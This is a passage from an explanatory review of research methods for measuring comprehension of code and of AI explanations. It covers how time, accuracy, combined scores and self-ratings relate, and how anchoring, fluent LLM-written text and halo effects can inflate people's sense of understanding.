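Two years later, *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (Sauro and Lewis, 2009) reported much higher correlations. The data came from 90 usability tests, mostly unpublished ones that companies had run on products such as printers, accounting software and websites. Averaged over seven ways of grouping the data, the correlations among time, errors, task completion and satisfaction with each task ranged in size from 0.44 to 0.60.

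Part of the gap comes from when people gave their ratings. In some of Sauro and Lewis's tests, people rated their satisfaction after each task. In others they rated the product once at the end, and some tests did both. When calculated from each person's averages, the correlations for ratings after each task were 0.43 with time and 0.45 with errors, compared with 0.25 and 0.16 for ratings at the end. Hornbæk and Law's figures for their most typical measures were 0.15 and 0.20, and many of their satisfaction ratings also seem to have come at the end. The timing of the ratings could therefore account for most of the gap in the satisfaction figures, although the comparison is imperfect because different tests used different ratings.

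Random error explains little of this drop. Sauro and Lewis found that the questionnaires people filled in at the end had an average reliability of 0.85, based on how consistently people answered the different items. A perfectly reliable questionnaire would raise a correlation of 0.25 only to 0.27. Sauro and Lewis think a more likely reason is that people who rate a whole product also draw on things outside the test, such as its brand or their past experience with it. Some questionnaires were much less reliable. In Hornbæk and Law's collection, the reliability of those that researchers had written themselves ranged from 0.21 to 0.92. At a reliability of 0.21, a true correlation of 0.6 with a perfectly reliable measure would appear as 0.27.

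The correlation between errors and efficiency also depends on the type of error. Hornbæk and Law separated errors along the way, such as clicking the wrong link, from errors in the final result, such as leaving a new bug in a program. Errors along the way correlated with efficiency at 0.44, while errors in the result correlated at only 0.16. Going back after clicking the wrong link takes time, but someone who hands in a wrong answer may have lost none. Sauro and Lewis combined both types in their data, and they say that errors along the way are far more common in ordinary usability tests.

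For comprehension research, 0.16 is probably the more relevant figure, because a wrong answer to a question about code or an AI system is an error in the result. Six of Hornbæk and Law's studies judged the quality of people's work or had an expert assess it, and none of them found a significant correlation between effectiveness and efficiency.

Sauro and Lewis also show with real data that the correlation depends on the unit of analysis. The correlation between time and errors was 0.47 when they compared people on the same task, 0.53 when they compared each person's averages, and 0.80 when they compared the averages for each task. Hornbæk and Law used the least averaged data they could, which for time and errors usually meant single attempts. The closest equivalent correlation in Sauro and Lewis's data is 0.54, so averaging cannot explain the whole gap between the two papers' results.

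Ceiling effects lower the higher correlations. On many tasks in Sauro and Lewis's collection, 90 to 100 percent of people succeeded. In their small example dataset, eight people attempted four tasks, and the correlation between time and errors was 0.58, 0.89 and 0.36 on three of them. Nobody made an error on the fourth, so its correlation could not be calculated.

The rest of the gap may come from differences in the tasks studied. Hornbæk and Law's collection ranged from pointing with a mouse to writing privacy rules, whereas Sauro and Lewis's consisted mostly of routine office tasks with a clear end, such as filing an expense report. Sauro and Lewis's figures are the better guide for an ordinary product test, but Hornbæk and Law's seem safer for a new kind of test, including most tests of AI explanations.

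### What the corrections cannot show

A researcher who knows both reliabilities can use Spearman's formula in reverse, dividing 0.33 by √(0.5 × 0.6) to recover the "true correlation" of 0.6. But this is only the correlation the two measures would have without random error, and it can be high even if neither measures understanding. For instance, two quizzes about a program's syntax could be perfectly reliable and correlate at 1.

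The formula also assumes that the random errors in the two measures are unrelated. But a reader who is tired that day may do badly on both, which makes the observed correlation too high. And because researchers have to estimate the reliabilities, the corrected correlation can exceed 1, which is impossible for a real correlation. For example, an observed correlation of 0.5 with estimated reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.5 gives a corrected value of 1.12.

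Sauro and Lewis also argued that their measures share an underlying construct of usability. For 325 people with scores on all five measures, they calculated the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation, and it captured 54 percent. A second analysis separated the measures into an objective group (time, errors and completion) and a subjective group (the two satisfaction ratings). Sauro and Lewis concluded that combining the measures into one score is reasonable. Hornbæk and Law, who had found weaker correlations, had concluded that a single score would lose important information.

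The dispute continued in 2018, when Noam Tractinsky called usability an umbrella term for a diverse set of things that researchers should measure separately. Lewis replied in *Is the Report of the Death of the Construct of Usability an Exaggeration?* that the evidence supports a common construct, at least in industrial tests. The correlations are consistent with Lewis's view but don't establish it. Errors slow people down, so errors and time would correlate even without a common construct.

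Hedge and colleagues show that correcting a correlation for noise can raise it substantially or still leave it low. Two of their tasks measure whether people can hold back a response. In one, people must not press a key when a certain letter appears, and in the other they must stop when they hear a tone. Correction raised the correlation between scores on these tasks from 0.52 to 0.90. For the flanker task and the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word that may spell a different colour, correction raised the correlation from 0.14 to only 0.25.

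Rouder and Haaf, in *A psychometrics of individual differences in experimental tasks*, reanalysed the same data with a model that estimates the noise in individual trials directly. They agree that noise can hide correlations, but their analysis favoured zero correlation between the Stroop and flanker tasks. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* similarly reports low correlations between tasks under every estimation method it used.

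Some of Hedge and colleagues' corrected correlations also had opposite signs. People who needed longer to stop at the tone made more extra mistakes when the arrows conflicted (0.26), but they slowed down less (−0.31). If all these scores reflected a single ability to control one's responses, both correlations should be positive. Hedge and colleagues suggest that some people consistently favour speed over accuracy, which could make the two scores disagree however precisely they are measured.

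## Why speed and correct answers can part ways

When people work faster on a given task, they make more mistakes, which psychologists call the *speed-accuracy trade-off*. Time and accuracy on a question about code therefore depend partly on how cautious readers choose to be, and two readers who understand the code equally well may choose differently.

In this invented example, two readers can each work at one of two paces:

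| | Hurried | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger reader | 20 s, 70% right | 60 s, 90% right |
| Weaker reader | 30 s, 50% right | 90 s, 70% right |

If both readers are careful, the slower one is less accurate, which is the pattern researchers usually expect. If the stronger reader is careful and the weaker one hurries, the slower reader is more accurate. If the stronger reader hurries and the weaker one is careful, both get 70 percent right, so their times don't predict their accuracy. The correlation between time and accuracy across people can therefore be negative, positive or zero, depending only on how cautious each person is.

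Experimenters influence whether participants favor speed or accuracy. Ajami and colleagues timed 220 professional programmers as they worked out what short snippets print. They displayed a countdown of 60 or 90 seconds to limit rechecking and added a "skip" button to discourage guessing, though people used the button for only 27 of 2,326 answers. Feitelson reports in *Considerations and Pitfalls for Reducing Threats to the Validity of Controlled Experiments* that Hofmeister and colleagues let participants try again after a wrong answer. People who can try again have less to lose by answering early, so the same code and question could produce different times and error rates in the two experiments.

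### When slower answers are better answers

In *The time on task effect in reading and problem solving is moderated*, Goldhammer, Naumann and colleagues (2014) examined when people who take longer are more likely to answer correctly. Their data came from 1,020 people aged 16 to 65 in the German trial of an international survey of adult skills. Participants worked on a laptop at home with no overall time limit. Some tasks tested reading, and others tested problem solving with digital tools, such as searching the web for something that meets several criteria.

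Practised readers recognise words and take in sentences automatically, so a quick answer to a reading question can be a sign of skill. An unfamiliar problem needs deliberate, step-by-step thinking, which takes time. Goldhammer and colleagues therefore expected slower answers to be correct less often in reading and more often in problem solving.

That is what they found. For a reading task of average difficulty, the effect of time was −0.61, meaning that people who took longer were less likely to be right. For an average problem-solving task it was +0.56. (Both figures are on the log-odds scale, where 0 means that time makes no difference.)

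The two sets of tasks also differed in difficulty, which may account for some of the contrast. A typical person had a 65 percent chance of getting a typical reading task right and a 33 percent chance on a typical problem-solving task. Within each set, the negative effect in reading was strongest on easy tasks, and the positive effect in problem solving was strongest on hard ones. The effects also varied widely from task to task. If they follow a bell curve, as the statistical model assumes, the effect would be positive for about one in five reading tasks and negative for more than one in four problem-solving tasks.

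The effect was also more negative in reading and less positive in problem solving among more skilled people, although the evidence for problem solving was weaker. This may be because some tasks that beginners have to work out are routine for experts.

Pooling easy and hard tasks can therefore hide opposite relationships between time and performance. Goldhammer and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment by Neubauer on reasoning with figures, in which time and test scores were uncorrelated overall. The correlation was negative for easy tasks, zero for medium ones and positive for hard ones.

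A few people who click through a test without trying can also make slowness look like an advantage, because they are fast and usually wrong. The OECD's *Measuring disengagement in the Survey of Adult Skills* uses time on task to detect such people and reports that disengagement sharply lowers the chance of a correct answer. Disengagement could explain part of the positive effect of time on task in problem solving, especially if people gave up more often on the harder tasks. Goldhammer and colleagues reduced the influence of extreme times but kept the answers that went with them. They also let people choose how long to spend, so their results do not show that making people take longer would improve their answers.

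### Slow code and surprising code

Muñoz Barón and colleagues name three code experiments that found no correlation between time and accuracy: Iselin (1988), Binkley and colleagues (2009), and Ajami and colleagues (2019). The last shows how time and errors can depend on different features of the code.

The researchers wrote 40 code snippets and gave each programmer between 11 and 15 of them. Most snippets checked whether a number fell within one of several ranges, but in different ways, such as with one long condition, a series of short ones or a loop. The programmers had to say what each snippet would print. The analysis used only the times of correct answers.

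Across the 40 snippets, average time and error rate had a correlation of 0.35, so snippets that took longer tended to produce more errors. Ajami and colleagues conclude that the two measures may reflect different effects, and Muñoz Barón and colleagues count the result as evidence of no correlation. "Weak correlation" would be more accurate, because the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.60, which excludes zero. The correlation is still lower than one might expect, since each snippet had about 58 answers and averaging usually raises a correlation. Among the dozen or so snippets that checked exactly three ranges, the correlation was 0.61, but with so few snippets the true value could be anywhere from just above zero to almost 0.9.

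Seven of the snippets were variations on a standard loop, which counts up from 0 and stops just before a limit. Programmers took 27 percent longer on loops that counted down. When a loop started at 1 or used an unusual stopping point, they took no longer, but their error rate rose by about 20 percent. They probably assumed the loop was standard and missed the change. Feitelson, who worked on the experiment, suggests that time reflects how difficult code is, while errors reflect how far it departs from what readers expect.

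Misleading names may have a similar effect. Feitelson describes a study in which he and Avidan showed programmers six real functions, either with their original variable names or with the letters a, b, c and so on. For three of the functions, the time people needed did not differ significantly between versions. Several people made mistakes, all in versions with the original names.

Ajami and colleagues also suggest that people take more care when code looks hard. One of their loops used arithmetic to calculate the ranges, and another read them from a list. The arithmetic version took the longest of the three-range snippets, while the list version had nearly the highest error rate. Programmers may have seen that the arithmetic needed attention and underestimated how hard the list version was. This explanation fits the speed-accuracy trade-off, but the difference between the two versions was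 not statistically significant.

Practice also affected speed and accuracy differently. With each additional question, programmers found the correct answer about 0.75 seconds faster. The error rate also fell, but mainly because people who made many mistakes dropped out. Among those who answered at least 11 questions, it did not fall significantly.

The other experiments used quite different tasks. Iselin varied the type of loop and whether conditions were positive or negative. Binkley and colleagues varied the length of variable names and tested how well people remembered them. Only Gilmore and Green (1984), who tested people who had never programmed, and Hall and Zweben (1986), who used cloze tests, found a correlation. Muñoz Barón and colleagues give no coefficients for these four experiments.

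Goldhammer and colleagues' results suggest that experiments might disagree partly because the same snippet is routine for some participants and a puzzle for others. But their results come from comparing people working on the same task, whereas the 0.35 comes from comparing snippets, and the two comparisons may give different results.

### What the question asks for

The wording of the question also affects whether time and accuracy agree. Arvan and colleagues collected 111 questions from earlier code comprehension studies and sorted them by what they ask about. Thirty-four required people to work through the code's execution, for example by predicting its output. Another 27 asked what the program or one of its parts is for, and 15 asked about matters such as whether one variable affects another. Thirty asked about visible details, such as how many loops there are or whether a variable starts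 at zero. Five fitted none of these groups.

A reader can answer some of these questions about the following function without knowing what it is for:

```python
def g(n):
    for d in range(2, n):
        if n % d == 0:
            return False
    return n > 1
```

The function divides n by 2, then by 3, and so on up to n − 1. The expression "n % d" gives the remainder. If any remainder is 0, the function returns False. Otherwise, it returns True if n is greater than 1.

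A reader only has to find the letter d to say whether it appears in a condition, but has to follow the steps to say what the function returns for 9. Dividing 9 by 2 leaves a remainder of 1, so the loop continues. Dividing 9 by 3 leaves no remainder, so the function returns False. A reader can get this answer right without noticing that the function checks whether a number is prime.

Feitelson uses the same kind of program to separate *interpretation*, following individual instructions, from *comprehension*, grasping what they achieve together. A reader who says that the code looks for smaller numbers that divide the input evenly has described it accurately, but in his view hasn't understood it until they say that it tests for primes. Readers use their situation model to answer a question about purpose, and mostly their program model to trace the steps.

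Even the choice of input changes what an output question measures. For 97, a reader who recognises the prime test can answer True almost at once, but a reader who traces the loop has to do 95 divisions, so time would separate the two well even if both answered correctly. For 91, the reader who recognises the test may quickly answer True because 91 looks like a prime, and so be wrong despite knowing what the function is for. The reader who traces the loop finds on the sixth division that 7 divides 91, and correctly answers False.

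Feitelson suggests hiding the code before asking for its output, so that people cannot trace it line by line. This makes it harder to answer without understanding the code's purpose, but it also tests memory, so the code must be too long to memorise but simple enough to understand. He also recommends using several types of question in one study. Arvan and colleagues' results support keeping the types separate, because the time students took on output questions matched engineers' judgements of difficulty, while their time on syntax questions did not.

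Experiments on indentation show how the choice of question could change a study's conclusion. In 1983, Miara and colleagues found that indentation had some effect on how well people understood a 102-line program. Their questions included whether all the variables were global, which required people to find the start of each function. Many years later, Bauer and colleagues repeated the study with 17-line functions, asked people to predict the output, and found no effect. Feitelson suspects that the structure of the newer code was too simple for indentation to matter. Indentation may help people find their way around a program without helping them predict its output, so the two results need not conflict.

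### Combining speed and accuracy into one score

Since each measure can mislead on its own, some researchers combine them. Feitelson says this makes sense only if time and accuracy reflect the same underlying thing. The formulas for combining them also treat mistakes very differently.

The most common approach is to analyse *the time taken for correct answers only*. This stops fast wrong guesses from counting as good performance, though lucky guesses still count. It can also make hard code look easy. Suppose ten people answer a question about one snippet correctly in an average of 40 seconds, while only the four strongest readers get another snippet right, in an average of 35 seconds. The second snippet has the better time because the average leaves out the people who struggled with it.

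Beniamini and colleagues divide the number of correct answers by the time taken, which gives *correct answers per minute*. This assumes that halving the time is worth as much as doubling the number of correct answers. Scalabrino and colleagues use a similar score based on the time a person saves compared with the slowest participant. One way to write it is:

score = share of correct answers × (1 − time taken ÷ longest time taken)

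In this invented example, three people answer ten yes-or-no questions:

| | Correct answers | Time | Correct answers per minute | Time-saved score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reader | 9 | 10 min | 0.9 | 0 |
| Quick reader | 7 | 5 min | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| Guesser | 5 | 1 min | 5.0 | 0.45 |

Both scores put the guesser first and the careful reader last. Under the time-saved formula, the slowest person always scores zero, even if all their answers are correct. If one participant left the computer for half an hour, everyone else's score would rise.

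Bergersen and colleagues give accuracy priority over speed. In the simplest version of their method, a wrong answer gets the lowest grade however fast it is, so guessing quickly doesn't help. A correct answer gets the highest grade if it is faster than the median time and the middle grade if it is slower. But this *median split* discards most of the information about time. If the median is 60 seconds, correct answers at 59 and 61 seconds get different grades, while correct answers at 61 seconds and five minutes get the same one. The median also depends on who took part, so a reader could get the top grade in a slow group and the middle grade in a fast one.

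A researcher can also treat a wrong answer after 50 seconds as evidence that the person would have needed more than 50 seconds to get it right. Statisticians call this *censoring*. This is reasonable for someone who runs out of time, but not for someone who misreads an unusual loop and confidently stops, because that person might never have found the mistake.

All of these combined scores hide the difference that Ajami and colleagues found between loops that slowed people down and loops that led them to wrong answers. Feitelson advises against combining time and accuracy when code contains misleading elements. Researchers often discover such elements only after seeing the results, so it is safer to report time and accuracy separately, even when a study also uses a combined score.

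### Timed tests of AI explanations

Researchers in explainable AI have used response times in much the same way. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested explanations made of if-then rules, in settings such as recommending medicines. Participants had to predict what the system would recommend, check whether a recommendation followed from the rules, or say whether it would change if an input changed. The researchers made the rules longer, defined new terms in them or repeated terms more often. More complex rules generally slowed participants, with new terms having the largest effect, but accuracy changed much less.

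An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the extra complexity did little harm. The times are fairly easy to interpret here because the rules fully determined the answer, and people could work it out by following them, as they would trace a short program. If most people eventually answer correctly, the time they take is a reasonable measure of their effort.

Response times are harder to interpret for a feature attribution, which gives the reader no rules to follow. Suppose people see the attribution for a loan application and have to predict the classifier's decision. Someone who answers "reject" within five seconds may understand the classifier well, or may have seen the long bar for late payments and stopped reading. To tell these two people apart, a researcher could include applications that the classifier approved despite late payments, because the person who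 stopped reading would still answer quickly but get those wrong.

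## Why people misjudge their own understanding

A person who sees one long bar for late payments and stops reading may also feel sure they understand the classifier. People cannot observe their own understanding directly, so they have to infer it, much as a researcher does. The psychologist Asher Koriat proposed in 1997 that they infer it from cues. Typical cues are how easily the material reads, how familiar it looks, how long it is and how hard they had to work. A self-rating is accurate only when these cues correlate with understanding.

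The function that averages clients' orders is short and has plain variable names. A reader may rate their understanding of it 5 out of 5 without noticing that it crashes in a month with no orders. A programmer could also squeeze the same calculation into one line:

```python
return sum(q for q in orders if q > 0) / sum(q > 0 for q in orders)
```

This version looks harder, so some readers would give themselves a lower rating even if they worked out exactly what it does.

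Effort is an ambiguous cue to understanding. A reader may work hard because the code is confusing or because they are checking it carefully. *The relation between students' effort and monitoring judgments* (2020), a meta-analysis, reports that the relationship between students' effort and their judgements of their own learning depends on the type of task.

People may also be judging their memory of a text instead of their understanding. Griffin, Wiley and Thiede, in *The effects of comprehension-test expectancies on metacomprehension accuracy*, found that readers who expected a memory test, and readers who did not know what kind of test to expect, made judgements that were better at predicting their memory of a text. Both groups seem to have judged how much they would remember, although a comprehension test requires them to connect ideas across the text.

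### Telling which texts one has understood

Psychologists have studied these judgements for decades using ordinary texts. In a typical experiment, people read several texts, predict how well they will do on a test of each one, and then take the tests. The researcher correlates each person's predictions with their scores. *How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?* (Prinz, Golke and Wittwer, 2020) combined the results of such experiments and found an average correlation of only 0.24 when readers had no special help. At that correlation, a typical reader would correctly pick which of two texts they had understood better about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing.

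Random error probably explains part of this. If the reliabilities were 0.5 and 0.6, as in the earlier example of a quiz and a rating, a true correlation of 0.44 would appear as 0.24. Even a correlation of 0.44 would allow for a lot of misjudgement.

The correlation measures only whether a reader ranks the texts in the right order. Suppose one reader predicts scores of 90, 80 and 70 percent on three texts and actually scores 60, 50 and 40. She ranks the texts correctly, even though she overestimates each score by 30 points. Another reader predicts 40, 50 and 60 and scores 60, 50 and 40. His predictions are right on average, but he ranks the texts in reverse. A researcher comparing explanations mainly needs people to get the order right. A bank deciding whether a loan officer understands its classifier well enough also needs the officer's predicted scores to be close to the actual ones.

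Researchers have had mixed success in improving these judgements. *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs*, a study of people's predictions of their own memory, reports that earlier attempts to correct errors in these predictions often failed, and brought only small gains when they worked. Prinz-Weiß found in an experiment with 51 students that headings in a text improved both comprehension and people's judgements of it. The review *Metacomprehension* argues that the usual experimental method may itself lower accuracy, and presents evidence that people can judge their comprehension very accurately under a different method. People may therefore be able to judge their comprehension more accurately than the figure of 0.24 suggests, since it was measured under the usual conditions.

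### The illusion of explanatory depth

Most people think they know how a zipper works until someone asks them to explain it. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zippers and flush toilets. After writing detailed, step-by-step explanations of some of the devices, the participants rated their understanding lower than before. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

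Rozenblit and Keil found much smaller drops in ratings, or none, when they asked about other kinds of knowledge, such as the capitals of countries or the plots of films. This suggests that people don't lower their ratings just because an experimenter asks a second time. People can easily check whether they know a capital by trying to recall its name. With a device, they can picture the visible parts and mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. In *Self-regulated learning*, an interview with Prinz, Hoffmann (2021) describes the same experience with texts, which people believe they have understood until they try to explain them to someone else.

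Chromik and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion in explainable AI using local explanations, which each cover a single decision. Seeing a few of these may make people feel that they know how the whole system works. According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), participants in the study rated their understanding of the system lower after being tested on it. The drop is good evidence that the first ratings were too high, or at least unstable, but it does not show whether the second ratings were accurate.

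### Developers who said they had understood

In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues compared whether programmers said they understood code with whether they could answer questions about it. They took 50 methods of roughly 30 to 70 lines from ten well-known Java projects and showed each of 63 people up to eight of them. Most participants were students, and 13 were professional developers. They could search online and open other code that a method used. When they were ready, they clicked a button to say that they had understood the method or that they could not.

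Those who claimed to understand then answered three questions with the code hidden. The first was about a name in the code, such as what "CMS" stands for. The second was about what the method used a particular piece of the project's own code for, and the third was the same question about a particular outside component.

People said they had understood in about 69 percent of the 444 evaluations. In about 20 percent of all evaluations, they said so but answered at most one of the three questions correctly, so about three in ten claims of understanding failed a fairly lenient test. Even the method people spent longest on, at 391 seconds, left two of them wrongly convinced they had understood it.

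The experiment could only detect overconfidence. People who said they could not understand a method got no questions and an automatic score of zero, although some of them might have answered correctly. These automatic zeros also inflate the correlation between claims and scores in this dataset. Some people who failed may have understood the method, because a person can follow what a method does without knowing or remembering what an abbreviation in it means.

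Scalabrino and colleagues also looked for features of the code and the programmer that correlated with claims of understanding and with correct answers. People were slightly less likely to claim understanding when the code had very long lines and slightly more likely when they had more Java experience, but these correlations were only about 0.13 in size. Experience had the same weak relationship with correct answers, so it seems to be a reasonable cue. The other features they single out for correct answers, such as the method's number of inputs, differ from those they single out for the claims. We would expect this if people judge code partly by its appearance, but the study tested 73 features, so a few correlations of this size could be due to chance.

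In follow-up interviews, researchers showed five developers the method with the worst scores. Four gave up on understanding it, yet two of the five called it understandable, including one who had not fully understood it. He said he had got the rough idea and would need more time because he did not know the project. "Is this code understandable?" and "Did you understand it?" are evidently different questions, so researchers who ask the first cannot assume they have an answer to the second.

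### Ratings that follow a displayed number

Some cues have nothing to do with the code. When people estimate a quantity, they tend to stay too close to a number they have just seen, which psychologists call the *anchoring effect*. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people to estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The number on the wheel influenced their answers.

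Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues tried this with code in *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020). Forty-three students each studied three Java methods in a programming window that displayed an invented "understandability" score beside the code. About half the students saw a 4 for every method and the rest saw an 8, on a scale where 10 means very hard. For each method, students worked out what it would return for five inputs and what its documentation said it should return, then rated how hard it was to understand.

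Students who saw a 4 gave the three methods a total of 15.4 points out of 30, while those who saw an 8 gave them 20.8. That is a difference of 1.8 points per method, almost half the 4-point gap between the displayed scores. A score that combined the students' speed and accuracy averaged 0.37 in both groups, so the false number shifted the ratings without any visible change in performance. However, the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect on performance in either direction.

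Few real studies display a score beside the code, and such a score is hard to miss. Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin (2022) therefore tested a subtler hint on 206 students and 50 professionals in *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions*. Before seeing the code, some participants were told that an expert system had rated its difficulty 3 out of 10, some were told the rating was 8, and the rest were told of no rating. Each participant then rated either an easy snippet or a hard one.

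The hint again shifted the ratings, for professionals as much as for students, but the choice of snippet mattered more. It accounted for about 17 percent of the variation in ratings, and the hint for about 3 percent. For the hard snippet, the students' average rating rose from 4.7 with the low hint to 5.3 with no hint and 6.2 with the high hint. But for the easy snippet, students with no hint gave the highest average rating. The researchers didn't ask participants questions about the code this time because they wanted to keep the study short.

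It may be sensible for people to adjust their rating of some code after hearing that an expert system found it difficult, but this doesn't help a researcher who wants to know how the code itself affected them. It can also mislead anyone validating a code metric, because developers who see the metric's score before giving their own will tend to agree with it even if it is worthless. Wyrich and colleagues point out that an experimenter can similarly bias ratings by reassuring a nervous participant that the code won't be too hard.

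### Explanations that explain nothing

In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had people ask to go first at a photocopier. When the request was small, "because I have to make copies" worked about as well as a real reason, even though everyone in the queue had to make copies. Researchers call such an explanation *placebic* because it has the form of an explanation but gives no new information.

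Shymanski and colleagues tested whether people give good explanations higher satisfaction ratings than placebic, or empty, ones. They asked 189 Americans to choose the age at which imaginary people should start drawing Social Security, the US state pension, to get the most money over their lifetimes. Participants practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each. A third of them saw only the answer. Another third also got a placebic explanation, for example that filing at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run. The last third instead got an *actionable* explanation, for example that this person would live long and should therefore file later to get higher monthly payments. All participants then took a test of ten new cases without explanations.

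On the test, people who had seen actionable explanations were off by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 years for placebic explanations and 2.9 years for none. The difference between the first two groups was statistically significant. Actionable explanations beat no explanations clearly on the bonus money people earned for accurate answers, but not quite significantly on the error in years. At the end, people rated three things on seven-point scales:

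| What people rated | One of the statements, in short | Placebic compared with actionable | Correlation with test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The practice section | It prepared me well for the test | no significant difference | −0.39 |
| The AI agent | I enjoyed the agent | equal to within half a point | −0.07 |
| The agent's power to explain | Its explanations gave me helpful insight | no significant difference, but equality not shown | −0.32 |

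Shymanski and colleagues conclude that satisfaction ratings cannot replace tests. The second row is their strongest evidence, but two of its three statements are about enjoyment, and there is no reason to expect people who enjoyed an agent to have learned more from it. The third row is closer to a self-rating of understanding. People who rated the explanations as more helpful made smaller errors, which seems to support self-ratings.

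However, participants saw their errors and their bonus after every test case, before they filled in the questionnaire. They may have given better ratings simply because they knew they had done well. To find out whether people can sense their own understanding, researchers have to ask them before they see their results.

Earlier experiments with empty explanations had conflicting results. Shymanski and colleagues report that Eiband and colleagues found that empty ("placebic") explanations raised people's trust in a system recommending healthy choices just as much as real ones did. But Nourani and colleagues found that people responded differently to meaningful and meaningless heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier. The results may differ because people can see for themselves whether a heatmap covers the relevant object, whereas few know enough about pensions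 to notice that an explanation is empty.

### More confident, but not necessarily better informed

Language models can now write fluent explanations of almost anything, which makes fluency a less trustworthy cue. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested whether such text helps people with the charts that explainable AI tools produce. They showed 128 people seven charts, including a feature attribution for a patient's risk of dying and a heatmap of a faulty circuit board. Each person saw every chart twice, once on its own and once with text written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Each time, they rated on a five-point scale their understanding of how the model behind the chart worked and their trust in its prediction.

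With the text, average perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Understanding ratings rose for every chart, by between 0.19 and 0.53 points. An earlier run with 63 other people and text by GPT-4o gave similar results, so the effect on the ratings is well established. But nobody took a test of what the charts meant, so we cannot tell whether people understood more or only felt that they did. Truss and colleagues raise both possibilities.

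Several details make it hard to interpret the gains as better understanding. The text for the circuit board, which produced the largest gain, also mentioned that heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82 to 93 percent. That is a reason to trust the system, but it does not help anyone read the heatmap. Participants did not spend significantly longer on pages with the text, even though those pages had much more to read. The text may have saved them time by making the chart clear, or they may have skimmed the text. Participants who called the explanations more helpful rated their understanding higher overall, but their ratings did not rise any more than other people's when the text appeared, so some people may just give high ratings to everything.

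Truss and colleagues also report that almost all of the gain in trust was associated with the gain in perceived understanding, and they suggest that people trusted the system more because they felt they understood it. The data fit this account, but they would look much the same if people had formed one favourable impression of the page with the text and expressed it in both ratings.

### Scales that agree too well

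A questionnaire with several statements is more reliable than a single rating, for the same reason that a longer quiz is. The best known in explainable AI is the *Explanation Satisfaction Scale*, which Hoffman and colleagues published in 2018. People say how far they agree with statements such as that the explanation is satisfying, that it has enough detail and that they understand from it how the system works. To choose the statements, Hoffman and colleagues asked judges whether each one was essential and calculated a *content validity ratio*:

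content validity ratio = (judges who say "essential" − half of all judges) ÷ half of all judges

If 15 of 20 judges call a statement essential, the ratio is (15 − 10) ÷ 10, or 0.5. It is 1 if all of them do and 0 if exactly half do. This procedure removes irrelevant statements, but it shows only that experts think a statement belongs on the questionnaire. A person who agrees with "I understand how the system works" may still be wrong. In 2022, Wyrich and colleagues knew of no validated questionnaire for code comprehension and warned that the single rating they used might be unreliable.

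Researchers often use separate scales for qualities such as satisfaction, trust and understandability. They then need *discriminant validity*, which is evidence that people's answers distinguish the things the scales are supposed to measure. Answers may agree so closely across scales that the scales effectively measure one thing. This is the opposite of the problem discussed so far, in which measures of the same thing disagree.

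Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, encountered this when they compared two ways of explaining why an AI system had marked a product review as fake. One highlighted words in the review. The other was a short text written by a language model, which gave reasons such as a contradiction in the reviewer's story. The study's 166 participants each compared the two explanations for several reviews. Overall, they preferred the text on all six scales used: satisfaction, understandability, trust, decision support, persuasiveness and cognitive load (mental effort).

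The researchers then used a factor analysis, which estimates how strongly the things the scales measure are correlated once random error in individual answers is removed. The correlations among the first five scales ranged from 0.87 to 0.99. Satisfaction and understandability correlated at 0.99, so those two scales measured practically the same thing. Another common check divides the average correlation between statements from different scales by the average correlation between statements from the same scale. This ratio should be below about 0.85 or 0.9 if the scales measure different things. For satisfaction and understandability it was also 0.99, meaning that statements correlated almost as strongly across the two scales as within them.

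Only cognitive load correlated weakly with the other five scales, at 0.21 to 0.35. People may be able to separate how hard an explanation is from how much they like it. But this was also the scale whose answers the researchers had to reverse, and statements worded in the opposite direction often look distinct only because some people misread them.

Naveed and colleagues suspect a *halo effect*, in which one overall impression influences every answer. They keep the six scales anyway because, they argue, the ideas behind them differ and each scale is reliable. The first reason is fair, since someone can understand an explanation without trusting it. But the distinction doesn't help a researcher if people's answers don't reflect it. Their results are better evidence for one finding, that people preferred the text, than for five separate findings about satisfaction, trust and the rest.

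The preference may come partly from familiarity. Naveed and colleagues first interviewed ten people about how they spot fake reviews, then instructed the language model to explain its verdicts in those terms, so the explanations matched the way people already think about fake reviews. The researchers did not check whether the explanations were faithful to the system's reasoning, so a high understandability rating could mean that people recognised their own reasoning rather than that they understood the system's.

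### Where self-ratings are useful

Self-ratings remain popular partly because one question takes a few seconds and works for any snippet or explanation, while a good comprehension test needs new questions for each one. Averages over many people can also be informative. In the experiment by Arvan and colleagues, students' average difficulty ratings matched the engineers' ranking fairly well. But averaging cannot remove the bias from a cue that misleads everyone in the same direction, such as a displayed score or fluent text.

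Ratings are also the natural way to measure people's impressions. Whether people will adopt a tool depends on how useful it seems to them. In 1989, the information systems researcher Fred Davis found that people's ratings of a program's usefulness correlated at 0.63 with how much they said they used it. The same people reported both, which probably raised the correlation. Still, a company that wants to know whether customers will open its explanations has good reason to ask them what they think, as long as it does not treat their answers as proof that they understood.

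Comparisons may work better than separate ratings. If one person gives everything a 4 or a 5 and another gives everything a 2 or a 3, differences between their ratings of two explanations reflect the people more than the explanations. Asking each person which of the two explanations was clearer removes that problem. It also makes anchors less harmful, if the same anchor applies to both options. But participants in Naveed and colleagues' study made this kind of comparison and still gave nearly the same answer on five different scales. Comparing explanations doesn't stop people from choosing the one that reads more smoothly.

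## What brain, eye and workload signals show

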